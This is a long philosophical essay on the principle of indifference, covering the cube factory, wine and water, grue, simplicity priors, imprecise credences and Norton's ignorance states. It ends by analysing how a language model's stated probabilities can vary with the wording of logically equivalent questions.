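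We often don't know which level is most basic, so Huemer suggests using the most basic level we are aware of. If we later discover a more basic one, he thinks we should change our credences to what they would have been if we had known about it from the start. When people disagree about which level is basic, he suggests moving to a more abstract question. In Smithson's example, psychologists don't know whether certain emotions cause certain political beliefs, the beliefs cause the emotions, or neither causes the other. Huemer would give each theory a credence of 1/3, then apply indifference within each theory to whatever that theory treats as basic.

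For the factory, equal credence in the two machines gives an average of 5/16, or about 0.31. This applies meta-indifference to machines, and the average again depends on which machines we list. Huemer allows that the probabilities may be indeterminate in some cases.

Smithson also explains why the missing information is a problem for Huemer in particular. We usually find out what explains what by gathering evidence, but on Huemer's view we need prior probabilities before we can weigh any evidence. His rule therefore requires us to know some explanatory priorities without evidence. We may know in this way that causes are prior to their effects, but not which quantity a particular factory controls.

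### Amounts of wine and water

Jeffrey Mikkelson had already used a similar ranking on the wine and water puzzle. He argued that the amounts of the two liquids are more basic than the ratio between them, so the uniform prior should be over the amounts. This is plausible, since a mixture has its ratio because of how much wine and water it contains. His proposal agrees with the 0.5 that the symmetry between wine and water supports. It also answers questions that the symmetry left open, for example giving a probability of 0.63 that the mixture contains between 2.5 and 7.5 cc of water. We can measure the amount of water in cubic centimetres, grams or molecules without changing the answer, because these are all proportional to one another, unlike a cube's edge and volume.

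To test the proposal, suppose that the 10 cc in van Fraassen's glass came from a well-stirred bowl into which somebody had poured between 1 and 9 litres of wine and, separately, between 1 and 9 litres of water. The glass must still contain between 1 and 9 cc of each liquid, but the amounts in the bowl now explain the amounts in the glass. If all pairs of amounts in the bowl are equally probable, the probability that the glass contains between 2.5 and 7.5 cc of water is 0.81 instead of 0.63. Or suppose that the drink came from a dispenser with a dial for the ratio of wine to water. The uniform prior then applies to the ratio, and the probability that the drink is at least half water is again 0.1.

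Mikkelson could reply that the amounts in the glass make up its ratio, however they got there. But this reply puts the order of composition above the order of causes, and the lamp and marbles showed why causes matter. We would need to know how somebody filled the glass to say that the two orders agree.

Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, credits Mikkelson with the first solution and offers several more. Burock concludes that a probability is meaningless apart from a sample space, the set of possible outcomes that contains the event. That is hard to dispute as mathematics, but someone deciding what to believe about the glass must still choose a sample space.

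### Natural properties

We could also ask which quantities are fundamental, regardless of how the cube came about. Philosophers use "perfectly natural" to describe the most fundamental properties, on which all others depend. The properties of basic physics are plausible examples. In *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, Bradley (2020) argues that we should give higher prior probabilities to more natural hypotheses.

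The main motivation is a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Bradley's small version, two emeralds are each either green or blue, and somebody will discover one before the other. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and discovered first, or blue and discovered second. It is "bleen" if it is blue and discovered first, or green and discovered second.

"Both are green" seems simpler than "one is green and the other is blue", so we might give each of the two uniform cases a probability of 1/3 and each of the two mixed cases 1/6. Finding that the first emerald is green then raises the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to 2/3. But a green emerald followed by a blue one is a pair of grue emeralds, so the mixed cases are the uniform ones in the language of grue and bleen. If we favour uniform cases in that language, finding that the first emerald is green lowers the probability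 that the second is green to 1/3. We can't choose between the languages by the form of their sentences, and Bradley answers that green is a more natural property than grue.

Bradley holds that we need only a description of a possible world to tell which of its properties are perfectly natural. In a world that obeys Newton's physics, for example, mass is perfectly natural and momentum is not. If that is right, naturalness has an advantage over explanatory priority, because we can apply it without knowing anything about the factory's machines.

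Naturalness may rule out descriptions that use contrived properties like grue, but the cube factory involves no such property. Choosing between two reasonable descriptions takes a more precise ranking of naturalness than anyone has given. Length is a good candidate for a fundamental quantity, and a uniform prior on edge length gives 1/2. Mass is Bradley's own example, and a uniform prior on mass gives 1/8, as does one on volume. Even if we could show that mass is more fundamental than length, we would still need a reason to put the uniform prior on mass rather than on its logarithm.

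### The length of a description

In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz proposes that hypotheses should get equal prior probabilities if they are equally simple and equally specific. Suppose only the gardener, the butler and the cook could have committed a murder, and we have no evidence about which one did. The three hypotheses seem alike in both respects, so each should get about 1/3, although Schwarz admits that their equal simplicity would be hard to prove. Equal specificity is required too because "it is windy and sunny" seems as simple as "it is windy or sunny" but is less probable.

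Schwarz was also trying to make indifference compatible with learning. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens in the world, each either black or white, and we have seen 100, all black. If every arrangement of colours were equally probable, the probability that the other 900 are all black would be 1 in 2^900. Schwarz suggests that we expect the rest to be black because that hypothesis is simpler than one in which the colour changes after the hundredth raven.

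The mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave the preference for simplicity a precise form. He treated a hypothesis as a computer program that produces a stream of data. He measured its complexity as the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, run that program. In the basic version, a hypothesis of complexity L gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. Hypotheses of equal complexity get equal weight, so the method includes a principle of indifference.

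Length depends on the language, however. Let K_A(h) be the length of the shortest description of hypothesis h in programming language A, and let K_B(h) be the length in language B. We can write a program in A that translates descriptions from B, and this translator has some fixed length c. Putting it in front of the shortest description in B gives a description in A, so:

K_A(h) ≤ K_B(h) + c

The same argument works in the other direction with a translator from A to B. If c is the length of the longer translator in bits, the description lengths of any hypothesis in the two languages differ by at most c bits. Mathematicians therefore say that description length is independent of the language up to a constant.

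The constant c can matter a great deal because it appears in an exponent. Changing the language can multiply or divide a hypothesis's weight by up to 2^c, so it can change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of up to 2^(2c), which is more than a million when c is only 10. Enough data can outweigh this effect. If every observation is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, 20 observations cancel a factor of 2^20. If c is 1,000, it could take 2,000 such observations, and with less data the choice of language can determine which hypothesis we consider more probable.

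Some data don't change the odds between two hypotheses. "All emeralds are green" and "emeralds discovered before next year are green and the rest are blue" fit every emerald seen so far equally well, so the odds between them are still the ones set at the start by the choice of language.

In the cube factory we have no data, and the probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 differ by a factor of four. That is a difference of only two bits, much smaller than most constants. A simple code reproduces the conflict. If we write a cube's edge as a fraction of 2 cm, using 20 binary digits, all the descriptions have the same length, so they get equal weight. The edge is below 1 cm exactly when the first digit is 0, which is true of half the descriptions. If we instead write the volume as a fraction of 8 cubic centimetres, again with 20 binary digits, the edge is below 1 cm exactly when the first three digits are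 000, which is true of one description in eight.

A universal machine would be more complicated, since special values, such as an edge of exactly 1.5 cm, would have shorter descriptions than their neighbours. But translating between a language based on edges and one based on volumes requires calculating cubes and cube roots, and the instructions for that take more than two bits. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the two languages will give the same answer about the factory.

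Schwarz says it is "completely unclear" what his principle implies about the cube factory. He thinks there must be a privileged language for measuring simplicity, because otherwise we couldn't say that expecting grue emeralds is irrational for everyone. He is tempted to require that the basic terms of this language stand for perfectly natural properties, but he isn't sure. With that requirement, an appeal to simplicity would leave the same choice between length and mass as an appeal to naturalness.

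### Similarity as distance

Another approach measures how similar the possibilities are. Decock and colleagues proposed a geometric principle of indifference in 2016, and Poth (2019) explains and extends it in *Conceptual Spaces, Generalisation Probabilities and Perceptual Categorisation*. The principle uses a conceptual space, a kind of map in which the distance between two points represents how different the corresponding things seem to us. A map of colours, for example, can have dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness. The prior probability that an unseen object belongs to a region is the size of that region divided by the size of the whole space.

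This gives a consistent answer to Keynes's question about the colour of a book. If the red region takes up a tenth of the colour space, the book is red with probability 1/10, whether we call the other possibilities "not red" or list them as blue, black and other. Splitting red into crimson, scarlet and other shades doesn't change this probability either, because the regions for those shades still add up to a tenth of the space.

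Distances can also settle a conflict that coordinates leave open. Imagine a flat colour map in which hue is the direction from a grey centre and saturation is the distance from it. A uniform prior on saturation gives a probability of 1/2 that a colour has less than half the maximum saturation, while assigning equal probabilities to equal areas gives 1/4. The direction and midpoint methods gave the same two answers for Bertrand's chord. If ordinary straight-line distance on the map represents similarity, we have a reason to measure regions by their area and accept 1/4.

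The main difficulty is that these distances depend on who makes the comparison. Poth discusses Roger Shepard's finding that people and animals generalise from one stimulus to another according to psychological distance, which can differ from physical distance. Two shades that a physicist would classify as green and yellow may be closer in psychological space than in wavelength. A creature with different eyes could have a different colour space, and would then have different prior probabilities about the same book.

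Bradley raises this problem for a proposal by Carnap that relied on sensory concepts. In Bradley's example, two people who have had no experiences agree on their priors, and then one of them acquires eyes that can detect infrared. On Carnap's proposal, that person's priors should change, even though neither person has learned anything about the outside world. The geometric principle has the same consequence if the new eyes change which colours seem similar. Someone who accepts that rational priors can vary between people may not mind, but the principle would then no longer give everyone with the same evidence the same credence.

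Even one person might have more than one similarity space for cubes. Comparing cubes by eye could give different distances between them than comparing them by lifting, and the probability of a short edge could differ between the two spaces.

### Which proposals use information the puzzle leaves out

Of these proposals, Huemer's most clearly requires a fact that van Fraassen left out, which is how the factory controls the size of its cubes. Mikkelson's requires a similar fact once we consider different ways of filling the glass. The other three require no more facts about the factory, but they have trouble choosing a description. Naturalness doesn't decide between length and mass, and description length can favour edge or volume, depending on which is easier to express in the chosen language.

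Similarity comes closest to choosing a description without the missing information, because people can judge for themselves how alike two cubes are. If they settle on one way of comparing cubes, they get a single coherent set of probabilities. But they have no reason to think the factory spreads its cubes evenly over the sizes as they perceive them. Huemer's rule does connect the probability to how the factory works, but only for someone who already knows something about the machine.

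## Whether ignorance should be a single number

The attempts to favor one description all aim to give someone who knows nothing about the cube factory a single probability of a cube having a short edge. Some philosophers reject that aim, arguing that the principle of indifference never implied such a number, or that a person with no evidence shouldn't have a precise credence.

### White's square

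Roger White adapted the cube factory to derive a contradiction without using probabilities. In his version, a factory makes square plates up to 2 feet wide, and so up to 4 square feet in area, and we know nothing else about them. White calls two propositions evidentially symmetric when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. "The side is below 1 foot" is symmetric with "the side is between 1 and 2 feet".
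2. "The area is below 1 square foot" is symmetric with "the area is between 1 and 2 square feet".
3. A side below 1 foot and an area below 1 square foot are the same event.
4. So "the area is between 1 and 2 square feet" is symmetric with "the side is between 1 and 2 feet", which means that the area is between 1 and 4 square feet.

The conclusion is that our evidence supports one area interval exactly as much as it supports a range of three intervals that includes it, although we haven't ruled out the other two. White finds this absurd and infers that at least one of the two symmetry judgements is false. Novack explains in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* that the argument relies on two assumptions about evidence. One is that symmetry is transitive, so if A is symmetric with B and B with C, then A is symmetric with C. The other is that adding live possibilities to a proposition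 increases its support.

This argument doesn't use the principle of indifference. White treats the principle as a conditional, on which we should have equal credence in two propositions if they are evidentially symmetric. If the symmetries don't all hold in the factory case, the case is not a counterexample to the principle.

A critic can answer that this is not the principle people wanted. Keynes's version requires only that we know of no reason to prefer one alternative, and someone outside the factory knows of no reason to prefer one length or area to another. White has to say that the evidence favours one side in at least one of these comparisons, though nobody can identify what favours it. As Greaves objected, we would still need to know which possibilities are symmetric before we could use the principle.

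Novack also thinks the principle has not failed, but he calls White's defence "a Pyrrhic victory" because it gives up the idea that two propositions are symmetric whenever we are ignorant of everything that bears on them. Novack finds that idea as plausible as the principle itself. He instead keeps all the symmetry judgements and denies that symmetry is transitive. In an example he credits to Branden Fitelson, a witness to a robbery tries to identify the colour of the getaway car from a long series of swatches, each indistinguishable from the next. The witness never has more reason to pick one swatch over the next, but may have much more reason to pick swatch 1 than swatch 1,000.

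This example depends on differences too small to see, but the plate example does not. Novack therefore also attacks a weaker assumption, which he calls Heredity, that is still enough to cause the problem. Applied to the plates, it means that if we lean neither way between "below 1 square foot" and "1 to 2 square feet", we must lean towards "1 to 4 square feet" over "below 1 square foot".

In his counterexample, a man is thinking of two statements, P and Q, and tells us only that they can't both be true but could both be false. Novack thinks we may lean neither way between P and not-P, between Q and not-Q, or between P and Q. But Q implies not-P, and not-P would also be true if both statements were false. Heredity would therefore require us to lean towards not-P over P, so Novack concludes that it is false.

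But from what the man told us, there are three possibilities: P is true, Q is true, or neither is. If we gave P and Q a probability of 1/2 each, we would have nothing left for the third, which he said was possible. So anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms must lean against at least one of the statements. Novack accepts that his defence means giving up the requirement that credences obey those axioms. His version of the principle can require us not to lean either way about the plate, but it can't give us a probability.

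### A range instead of a number

A person can have no more reason to believe a claim than to disbelieve it either because the evidence is balanced or because there is hardly any evidence. A single number doesn't distinguish these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a coin known to be fair, which has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A credence of 1/2 in heads seems to suit both, although we know far more about the fair coin.

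Low probabilities have the same defect. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, considers the claim that Shakespeare's *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. This claim gets a probability of 1/20,000 if we spread our credence evenly over 20,000 possible lengths. We might give a similarly low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film based on the play. But we would be astonished to learn that he wrote the screenplay, and not at all surprised to learn that the word count was right.

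On the imprecise view, a set of probability functions represents a person's beliefs. Philosophers often compare the set to a committee. Each member has coherent credences and updates on new evidence in the usual way, and the person holds whatever opinions all the members share. For a single proposition, the person has a range of credences instead of one.

Suppose we represent a person's uncertainty about the cube factory with three priors, uniform on edge length, face area and volume respectively. They give an edge below 1 cm probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the person's credence ranges from 1/8 to 1/2. If we also include every weighted average of the three priors, the credence covers every value in between. The range stays the same if we describe the event as a volume below 1 cm³, because each prior gives equivalent events the same probability.

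This is a coherent way to avoid choosing among the three priors, but it still depends on which priors we admitted. None of them gives a short edge a probability above 1/2, so together they favour large cubes, although we have no evidence for large cubes. Adding a uniform prior on the square root of the edge would raise the top of the range to 0.71, and adding one on the tenth power would lower the bottom to about 0.001. If we admitted a uniform prior on every positive power, the range would include every number strictly between 0 and 1.

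James Joyce and Brian Weatherson argued for a similar range on different grounds. They held that we can treat all the lengths and all the areas equally by giving each the same interval of credences, and proposed the interval from 0 to 1. Rinard (2014), in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, proves that no interval that stops short of both 0 and 1 will work.

Her proof uses the two lengths and four areas from White's square. The two lengths are each other's negations, so they can share an interval only if it is symmetric about 1/2. If the interval is 0.1 to 0.9, some member must give 0.9 to an area below 1 square foot, which leaves 0.1 for the other three areas together. But each of those must have at least 0.1, so they need at least 0.3. The same problem arises for any interval from c to 1 − c, because three areas that each need at least c would have to share a total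 of c, which is possible only if c is 0.

If ignorance is represented by the set of all probability functions, it doesn't depend on how a quantity is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a practical example from climate science, where the time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls. A prior that is uniform over the time is not uniform over the speed, but the set of all probability functions is the same for both.

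The price is that a person who starts with the full range can't learn. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, imagines an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one tenth are. If a committee member gives the all-green hypothesis a probability of p, then drawing one green marble changes it to:

p ÷ (0.1 + 0.9p)

A member who started at 1/2 moves to 0.91, and a member who started at 1/11 moves to 1/2. Members at 0 and 1 don't move. Every value between 0 and 1 is still held by some member, so the range is the same as before. It would still be 0 to 1 after four billion green draws, because some members started with probabilities low enough to remain doubtful. Leaving out 0 and 1 doesn't help, since there are always members as close to 0 as we like.

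Rinard also argues that the full range misdescribes ignorance from the start. Suppose we know that one urn contains only green marbles and know nothing about the colours in another. We should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn. Every committee member must therefore give drawing green from the second urn a probability below 1, which excludes 1 from the range.

Many statisticians who use sets of probabilities prefer what Benétreau-Dupin calls near-ignorance, a wide range that leaves out the extremes. If we start with a range of 0.05 to 0.95 for the all-green hypothesis, three green draws raise the bottom of the range to 0.98. But Rinard objects that any choice of endpoints for a narrower range looks arbitrary. She suggests treating a range as an incomplete description, which rules out the credences outside it without implying that all those inside it are equally good.

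Near-ignorance also depends on how we divide the possibilities. In Benétreau-Dupin's example, three committee members consider three rival hypotheses, and each member gives 0.9 to a different hypothesis and 0.05 to each of the others. Each hypothesis then has a range of 0.05 to 0.9, but two of them combined have a range of 0.1 to 0.95. Someone who had started with the combined hypothesis and the remaining one would have given both the same range. Rinard's proof shows that we can't remove this dependence for the lengths and areas by picking better endpoints.

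### White's coin

White's objection to imprecise credences uses a fair coin. Let X be a statement about which we know nothing. White knows whether X is true. He writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He covers the coin's original markings so that we can see only the labels, and tosses it. Before we look, our credence in heads should be 1/2.

Suppose the coin lands with "X" on top. It has then landed heads if and only if X is true, so our credence in heads must now equal our credence in X. If our credence in X ranges from 0 to 1, our credence in heads widens from 1/2 to that full range, an effect called dilation. The same happens if "not-X" lands on top, so we know before looking that our credence in heads will widen to the full range.

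White thinks this is irrational, because a label that means nothing to us shouldn't change our opinion about a fair coin. The result also seems to break the Reflection Principle, under which our present credence should match the credence we expect to have later. If every possible observation would lead us to a range of 0 to 1, it is hard to see why we should have a precise credence of 1/2 now.

Supporters of imprecise credences can reply that the label is evidence for every member of the committee except one who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. A member who gives X a probability of 0.9 will move to 0.9 for heads on seeing "X" and to 0.1 on seeing "not-X". The two labels are equally likely to appear, so the average of the two later credences is 0.5, and this member satisfies the Reflection Principle. The committee's range widens because its members disagree about what the label shows.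 The two labels also produce different committees with the same overall range, since the member at 0.9 after one label is at 0.1 after the other.

The reply explains the widening well, but some discomfort remains. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's version of the imprecise view still leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the Reflection Principle. Dilation also weakens a result by the statistician I. J. Good that, roughly, free information has positive expected value. A person about to bet on heads at slightly favourable odds could have a reason not to look at the label, because they would then no longer know what the bet was worth.

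Wide ranges cause difficulties for other decisions too. Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. One loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. If your credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1, each bet's expected value ranges from −£10 to £15, so refusing either one seems permissible. But accepting both guarantees a £5 gain. Critics pointed out that at least one decision rule for imprecise credences forbids refusing both bets, as Elga has acknowledged. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the same rule has counterintuitive consequences in other decisions.

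### A value that doesn't add up

John Norton goes further and denies that complete ignorance has anything to do with probability. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), he argues that the principle of indifference is close to a platitude and that the contradictions come from assuming that beliefs must be probabilities. He proposes assigning the same degree of belief, I, to every contingent proposition (one that is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction).

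One derivation uses Keynes's example of a man from an unknown country. Indifference gives France, Ireland and Great Britain the same degree of belief, I. It also gives France and the British Isles the same degree, so the British Isles must have I too. Norton requires ignorance to stay the same in this way when we merge or split possibilities. Repeating the argument gives I to every contingent proposition we can build from the list. If I were a probability, the British Isles would have to get twice as much as France, because they combine Ireland and Great Britain, but Norton doesn't require degrees of belief to add like probabilities.

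His other derivation relies on invariance under negation. Suppose a code book assigns a number to each possible message about two matters, "land" and "sea". We then learn that the sender is using a different book, where each number stands for the negation of the original message. If we are completely ignorant, the switch shouldn't change our degree of belief in the message with any given number, so our degrees of belief in "sea" and "not sea" must be equal.

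To show that different pairs also share a degree, Norton adds that a proposition never has less support than something that implies it. "Land and sea" implies "sea", and "not sea" implies "not both". Writing the degree of each proposition in brackets, we get:

[land and sea] ≤ [sea] = [not sea] ≤ [not both] = [land and sea]

The chain begins and ends with the same degree, so all the degrees in it are equal. Similar chains connect the remaining contingent propositions.

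Norton also argues that no prior can represent complete ignorance. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. We could instead describe it by y = 1 − x, or by z = 1 − √(2x − x²). Each of these also runs from 0 to 1, and applying the same formula again gives x back. Norton argues that since x is related to y in the same way as y is to x, an ignorant person must use the same distribution for both, and likewise for x and z.

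The probability that x is below 0.5 must equal the probability that x is above 0.5, using y, and the probability that x is above 0.134, using z. The range from 0.134 to 0.5 must therefore have zero probability. Repeating the argument with thresholds other than 0.5 gives zero probability everywhere, which no probability distribution allows.

Norton's state gives an area of 1 to 2 square feet the same degree of belief as an area of 1 to 4, which is the conclusion White found absurd. Norton can accept it because he requires only that the wider proposition have no less support than the narrower one. Eva objects in *Principles of Indifference* that this leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone has a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 if the area is between 1 and 2 square feet, and can exchange it for a ticket that pays the same amount if the area is between 1 and 4. If they are equally confident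 of winning with either ticket, they shouldn't pay even a cent for the exchange, although the new ticket wins whenever the old one does and also wins if the area is between 2 and 4.

A supporter of Norton could answer that we can see the new ticket is better without consulting any degree of belief. That is true, but then the ignorance value plays no part in the choice. It also wouldn't help us choose between two tickets that win in different cases, where neither is better in this obvious way.

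Norton grants that the values in his ignorance state don't add like probabilities and don't update in the usual Bayesian way. Benétreau-Dupin argues that the set of all probability functions satisfies nearly everything Norton asks of an ignorance state, but updating that set on evidence is also a problem. Norton is dissatisfied with such sets because they use additive probabilities to imitate a state that isn't additive. He thinks his own state is useful for reasoning about physical systems whose laws allow several outcomes without assigning them probabilities.

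Eva proposes that an ignorant person should not compare the members of a partition, even to judge them equally plausible. This allows the person to be more confident in "1 to 4 square feet" than in "1 to 2", because those propositions aren't mutually exclusive. Eva proves that, given a weak further condition, someone with no evidence ranks one proposition above another only when logic requires it.

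Eva returns to Rinard's urn to explain how such a person can learn. Before any draw, the person makes no comparison between "all green" and "one tenth green", but does judge "all green, and we draw green" more plausible than "one tenth green, and we draw green". After a green draw, the person therefore ranks "all green" higher. But a probability function is consistent with the earlier judgement only if it assigns "all green" a probability above 1/11, so the person has already ruled out being very doubtful that the marbles are all green.

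## Three ways a model's probability can depend on the description

Philosophers can decline to put a number on the cube factory question, but a language model will usually give one. We can ask a model for the probability that a cube's edge is below 1 cm, that the area of a face is below 1 square centimetre, or that the volume is below 1 cubic centimetre. All three questions describe the same event, but a model can reasonably answer them differently if the wording reveals something about the factory. Even if its answers are equal, they can still be arbitrary.

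We first take the model's probability to be its stated confidence, and assume that it gives the same number whenever we repeat a question.

### Arbitrary but coherent answers

Suppose one model answers 1/2 to all three questions and another answers 1/8 to all three. A uniform prior on edge length would produce the first set of answers, and a uniform prior on volume would produce the second. Neither model's answer changes with the wording, so neither is incoherent on these questions. But one probability is four times the other, and nothing in the puzzle justifies preferring either. This is Bertrand's problem proper, and it remains even if someone uses one description consistently, because another person could choose a different one with as much justification.

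Betting arguments can't resolve this disagreement. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a Dutch book exists against anyone whose betting rates violate the probability axioms. If the rates obey the axioms, then roughly speaking no finite set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss. A person who bets according to 1/2 and a person who bets according to 1/8 are therefore equally safe from a Dutch book, and so is a forecaster who is certain of one outcome for no reason. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 per cent, and whose forecasts are coherent but probably not accurate.

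Three equal answers are also weak evidence that a model is coherent. Suppose the model that answered 1/2 also gives 1/2 for a volume below 4 cubic centimetres, the lower half of the range from 0 to 8. This leaves no probability for volumes between 1 and 4 cubic centimetres. If the model answers 3/8 when asked about that interval directly, which is the interval's share of the range, its answers conflict, because 1/2 and 3/8 don't add up to 1/2. Andrews and Sarkar point out that their measure of incoherence can only stay the same or rise as we add events to a test. Two questions can be enough to show that a model is incoherent, but a model that answers a short list coherently may still be incoherent on a longer one.

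### Incoherent answers

Suppose a model answers 1/2 when we ask about the edge, 1/4 when we ask about the area of a face, and 1/8 when we ask about the volume. We get the same answers by applying the principle of indifference separately to each quantity.

Someone who trades at the model's probabilities will buy a £1 ticket on the edge for 50p and sell a £1 ticket on the volume for 12.5p, like the bookmaker's customer earlier. The loss is the same whatever the size of the cube:

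| | Edge below 1 cm | Edge of 1 cm or more |
|---|---|---|
| Edge ticket, bought for 50p | +50p | −50p |
| Volume ticket, sold for 12.5p | −87.5p | +12.5p |
| Total | −37.5p | −37.5p |

Neither of the two coherent models exposes its user to a certain loss. If one person follows the model that answers 1/2 and buys a ticket for 50p, and another follows the model that answers 1/8 and sells one for 12.5p, a bookmaker who trades with both can still make 37.5p for certain, but each person has a chance of winning. Only a person or company that used both models would be sure to lose.

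Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit of total stake, where the stake is the amount a ticket pays out. With a total stake of £1, the trader can deal in half of each ticket and make 18.75p, so the score here is 0.1875. The score is also the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent. Changing all three to 0.3125 would move the edge and volume answers by 0.1875 each and the area answer by less. None of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock market forecasts scored zero.

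A user can avoid the loss by refusing the bets, and may never be offered them. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a bookmaker could also reverse the bets and hand the incoherent person a guaranteed gain. Armendt (1993) argues in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* that the loss only illustrates an existing fault. He takes this reading from Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". Armendt calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency, which means valuing the same thing in two different ways at the same time. It may be a minor fault, and other considerations can outweigh it, but it doesn't depend on anyone placing a bet. For example, a warehouse manager who asked the model about edges when ordering boxes, and about volumes when booking lorries, would be planning for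 two different sets of cubes.

When a model gives a probability of 1/2 in one conversation and 1/8 in another, the difference is closer to a divided mind than to a change of mind. A person who gave both answers might have changed their mind in between, but a model normally learns nothing between separate conversations and its parameters stay the same, so both answers were available from the start.

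A better excuse is that the two questions may be hard to recognise as equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses people who are unsure of a logical truth. Their credence is open to a Dutch book, but it may be more reasonable than groundless certainty. This excuse has some force for Bertrand's chords, because converting a condition on the angle into one on the distance from the centre takes trigonometry. It is weak for the cubes, since a cube with a 1 cm edge obviously has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre.

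### When the wording is evidence

The argument against the incoherent model assumes that the edge question and the volume question come with the same information. Sometimes they don't. Suppose that 70 per cent of cube factories produce cubes with uniformly distributed edges, and that the other 30 per cent produce cubes with uniformly distributed volumes. Suppose also that people describe 90 per cent of the factories of each kind by the quantity that is uniform there, and the rest by the other quantity. We know all this, and someone now describes one factory to us. Out of 1,000 factories, the numbers would be:

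| | Described by edge | Described by volume | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in edge | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Uniform in volume | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

A cube has an edge below 1 cm with probability 1/2 in a factory of the first kind and 1/8 in a factory of the second. The best answers are therefore:

Edge wording: (630 × 1/2 + 30 × 1/8) ÷ 660 = 0.48

Volume wording: (70 × 1/2 + 270 × 1/8) ÷ 340 = 0.20

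Wording ignored: (700 × 1/2 + 300 × 1/8) ÷ 1,000 = 0.39

Someone who answered 0.39 every time would be coherent but would make worse forecasts. We can score each forecast by its squared distance from the truth, counting a short edge as 1 and a long edge as 0, so that lower scores are better. The average score is 0.237 for someone who ignores the wording and 0.220 for someone who uses it.

How much the two answers should differ depends on how often people describe a factory by the quantity that is uniform there. If they did so for only 70 per cent of factories, the best answers would be 0.44 and 0.31. At 50 per cent, the wording would give no evidence about the factory, and both answers would be 0.39. If people always used the uniform quantity, the best answers would be 1/2 and 1/8, the same probabilities with which our trader lost 37.5p. So we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a model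 is incoherent or is making good use of evidence.

*Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* defines two wordings as information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to their choice from which one the speaker uses. Two wordings can be logically equivalent without being information equivalent. The paper presents evidence that speakers tend to describe things in terms of whatever has increased, so a listener who hears that a glass is half empty, for example, has some reason to think it was fuller before. The paper argues that responding differently to two wordings is irrational only if they are information equivalent.

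The answers 0.48 and 0.20 don't lead to a sure loss as long as each factory comes with only one description, because nobody can trade on both answers for the same factory. But a trader who picks the wording can describe one factory by its edges in one conversation and by its volumes in another, sell the ticket for 48p, buy it back for 20p, and keep 28p whatever the cube's size. The 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to descriptions that a trader chose for profit, so the model's user should have answered 0.39 both times.

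*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that a model trained to predict text can give the same claim different probabilities depending on how the question is written, even if its training succeeds completely. In the proof, half of the training text comes from an author who always asserts some claim and half from an author who always denies it, and the two tend to write in different styles. Suppose the first author wrote 90 per cent of the text in the first style, and the second author wrote 90 per cent of the text in the second. A model that predicted this text perfectly would affirm the claim with probability 0.9 after a question in the first style and 0.1 after a question in the second. A trader who could ask in both styles could buy tickets on the claim at 0.1 and sell them at 0.9, for a guaranteed profit of 0.8 per ticket. More data or a larger model wouldn't help,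 because these are the correct predictions about the text.

Dragonevskiy grants that responding to style in this way isn't irrational, since style is evidence about the author. The fault, on this view, is a mismatch between training, which rewards imitation of authors, and use, where the person asking can choose any style. The proof also differs from the factory example because the description of a factory was evidence about its cubes, while an author's style is evidence only about who is writing, not about whether the claim is true. A model can therefore respond correctly to wording when predicting text, yet give answers that would be unreasonable as opinions about the world.

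Dragonevskiy assumes that the wording of a user's question carries no evidence about the answer. This is right when a researcher translates one question into several forms. It is less convincing for ordinary users, since a person who asks about the volume of iron cubes may well work with a foundry that pours them by volume. Dragonevskiy requires a model to give the same probability only across wordings that its deployers have declared equivalent, so the deployers would have to decide which kind of user to expect.

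Two checks can test whether a model's answers could be a reasonable response to wording. The first adds a statement to the prompt that a coin toss determined whether the question mentions edges or volumes, so the wording is no longer evidence. A reasonable difference between the answers should then disappear, while an incoherent one may remain. The second compares the answer given when the prompt leaves the wording open with the weighted average of the answers under each wording. In the factory example, the two wordings occur with probabilities 0.66 and 0.34, and the best answers are 0.483 and 0.202 to three decimal places. Their weighted average, 0.66 × 0.483 + 0.34 × 0.202, is about 0.39, which is the answer for someone who doesn't know which wording was used. This equality must hold in general, because evidence that could raise a probability must also be able to lower it. If a model gave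 0.2 under one wording, 0.1 under the only other, and 0.4 when the prompt left the choice between them open, no facts about factories could justify all three answers.

### Probabilities of text and probabilities of claims

So far we have treated the number the model writes down as its probability. If we use token probabilities instead, we need an extra step before we can say whether the model is coherent about cubes.

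A language model has a definite probability distribution over strings of tokens. To get the probability of a reply, we multiply the probabilities of its successive tokens. If "immediate" has probability 0.5 and "escalation" has probability 0.8 after "immediate", then "immediate escalation" has probability 0.4. Unlike with the chords, we don't have to choose a measure, because the vocabulary is a fixed, finite list.

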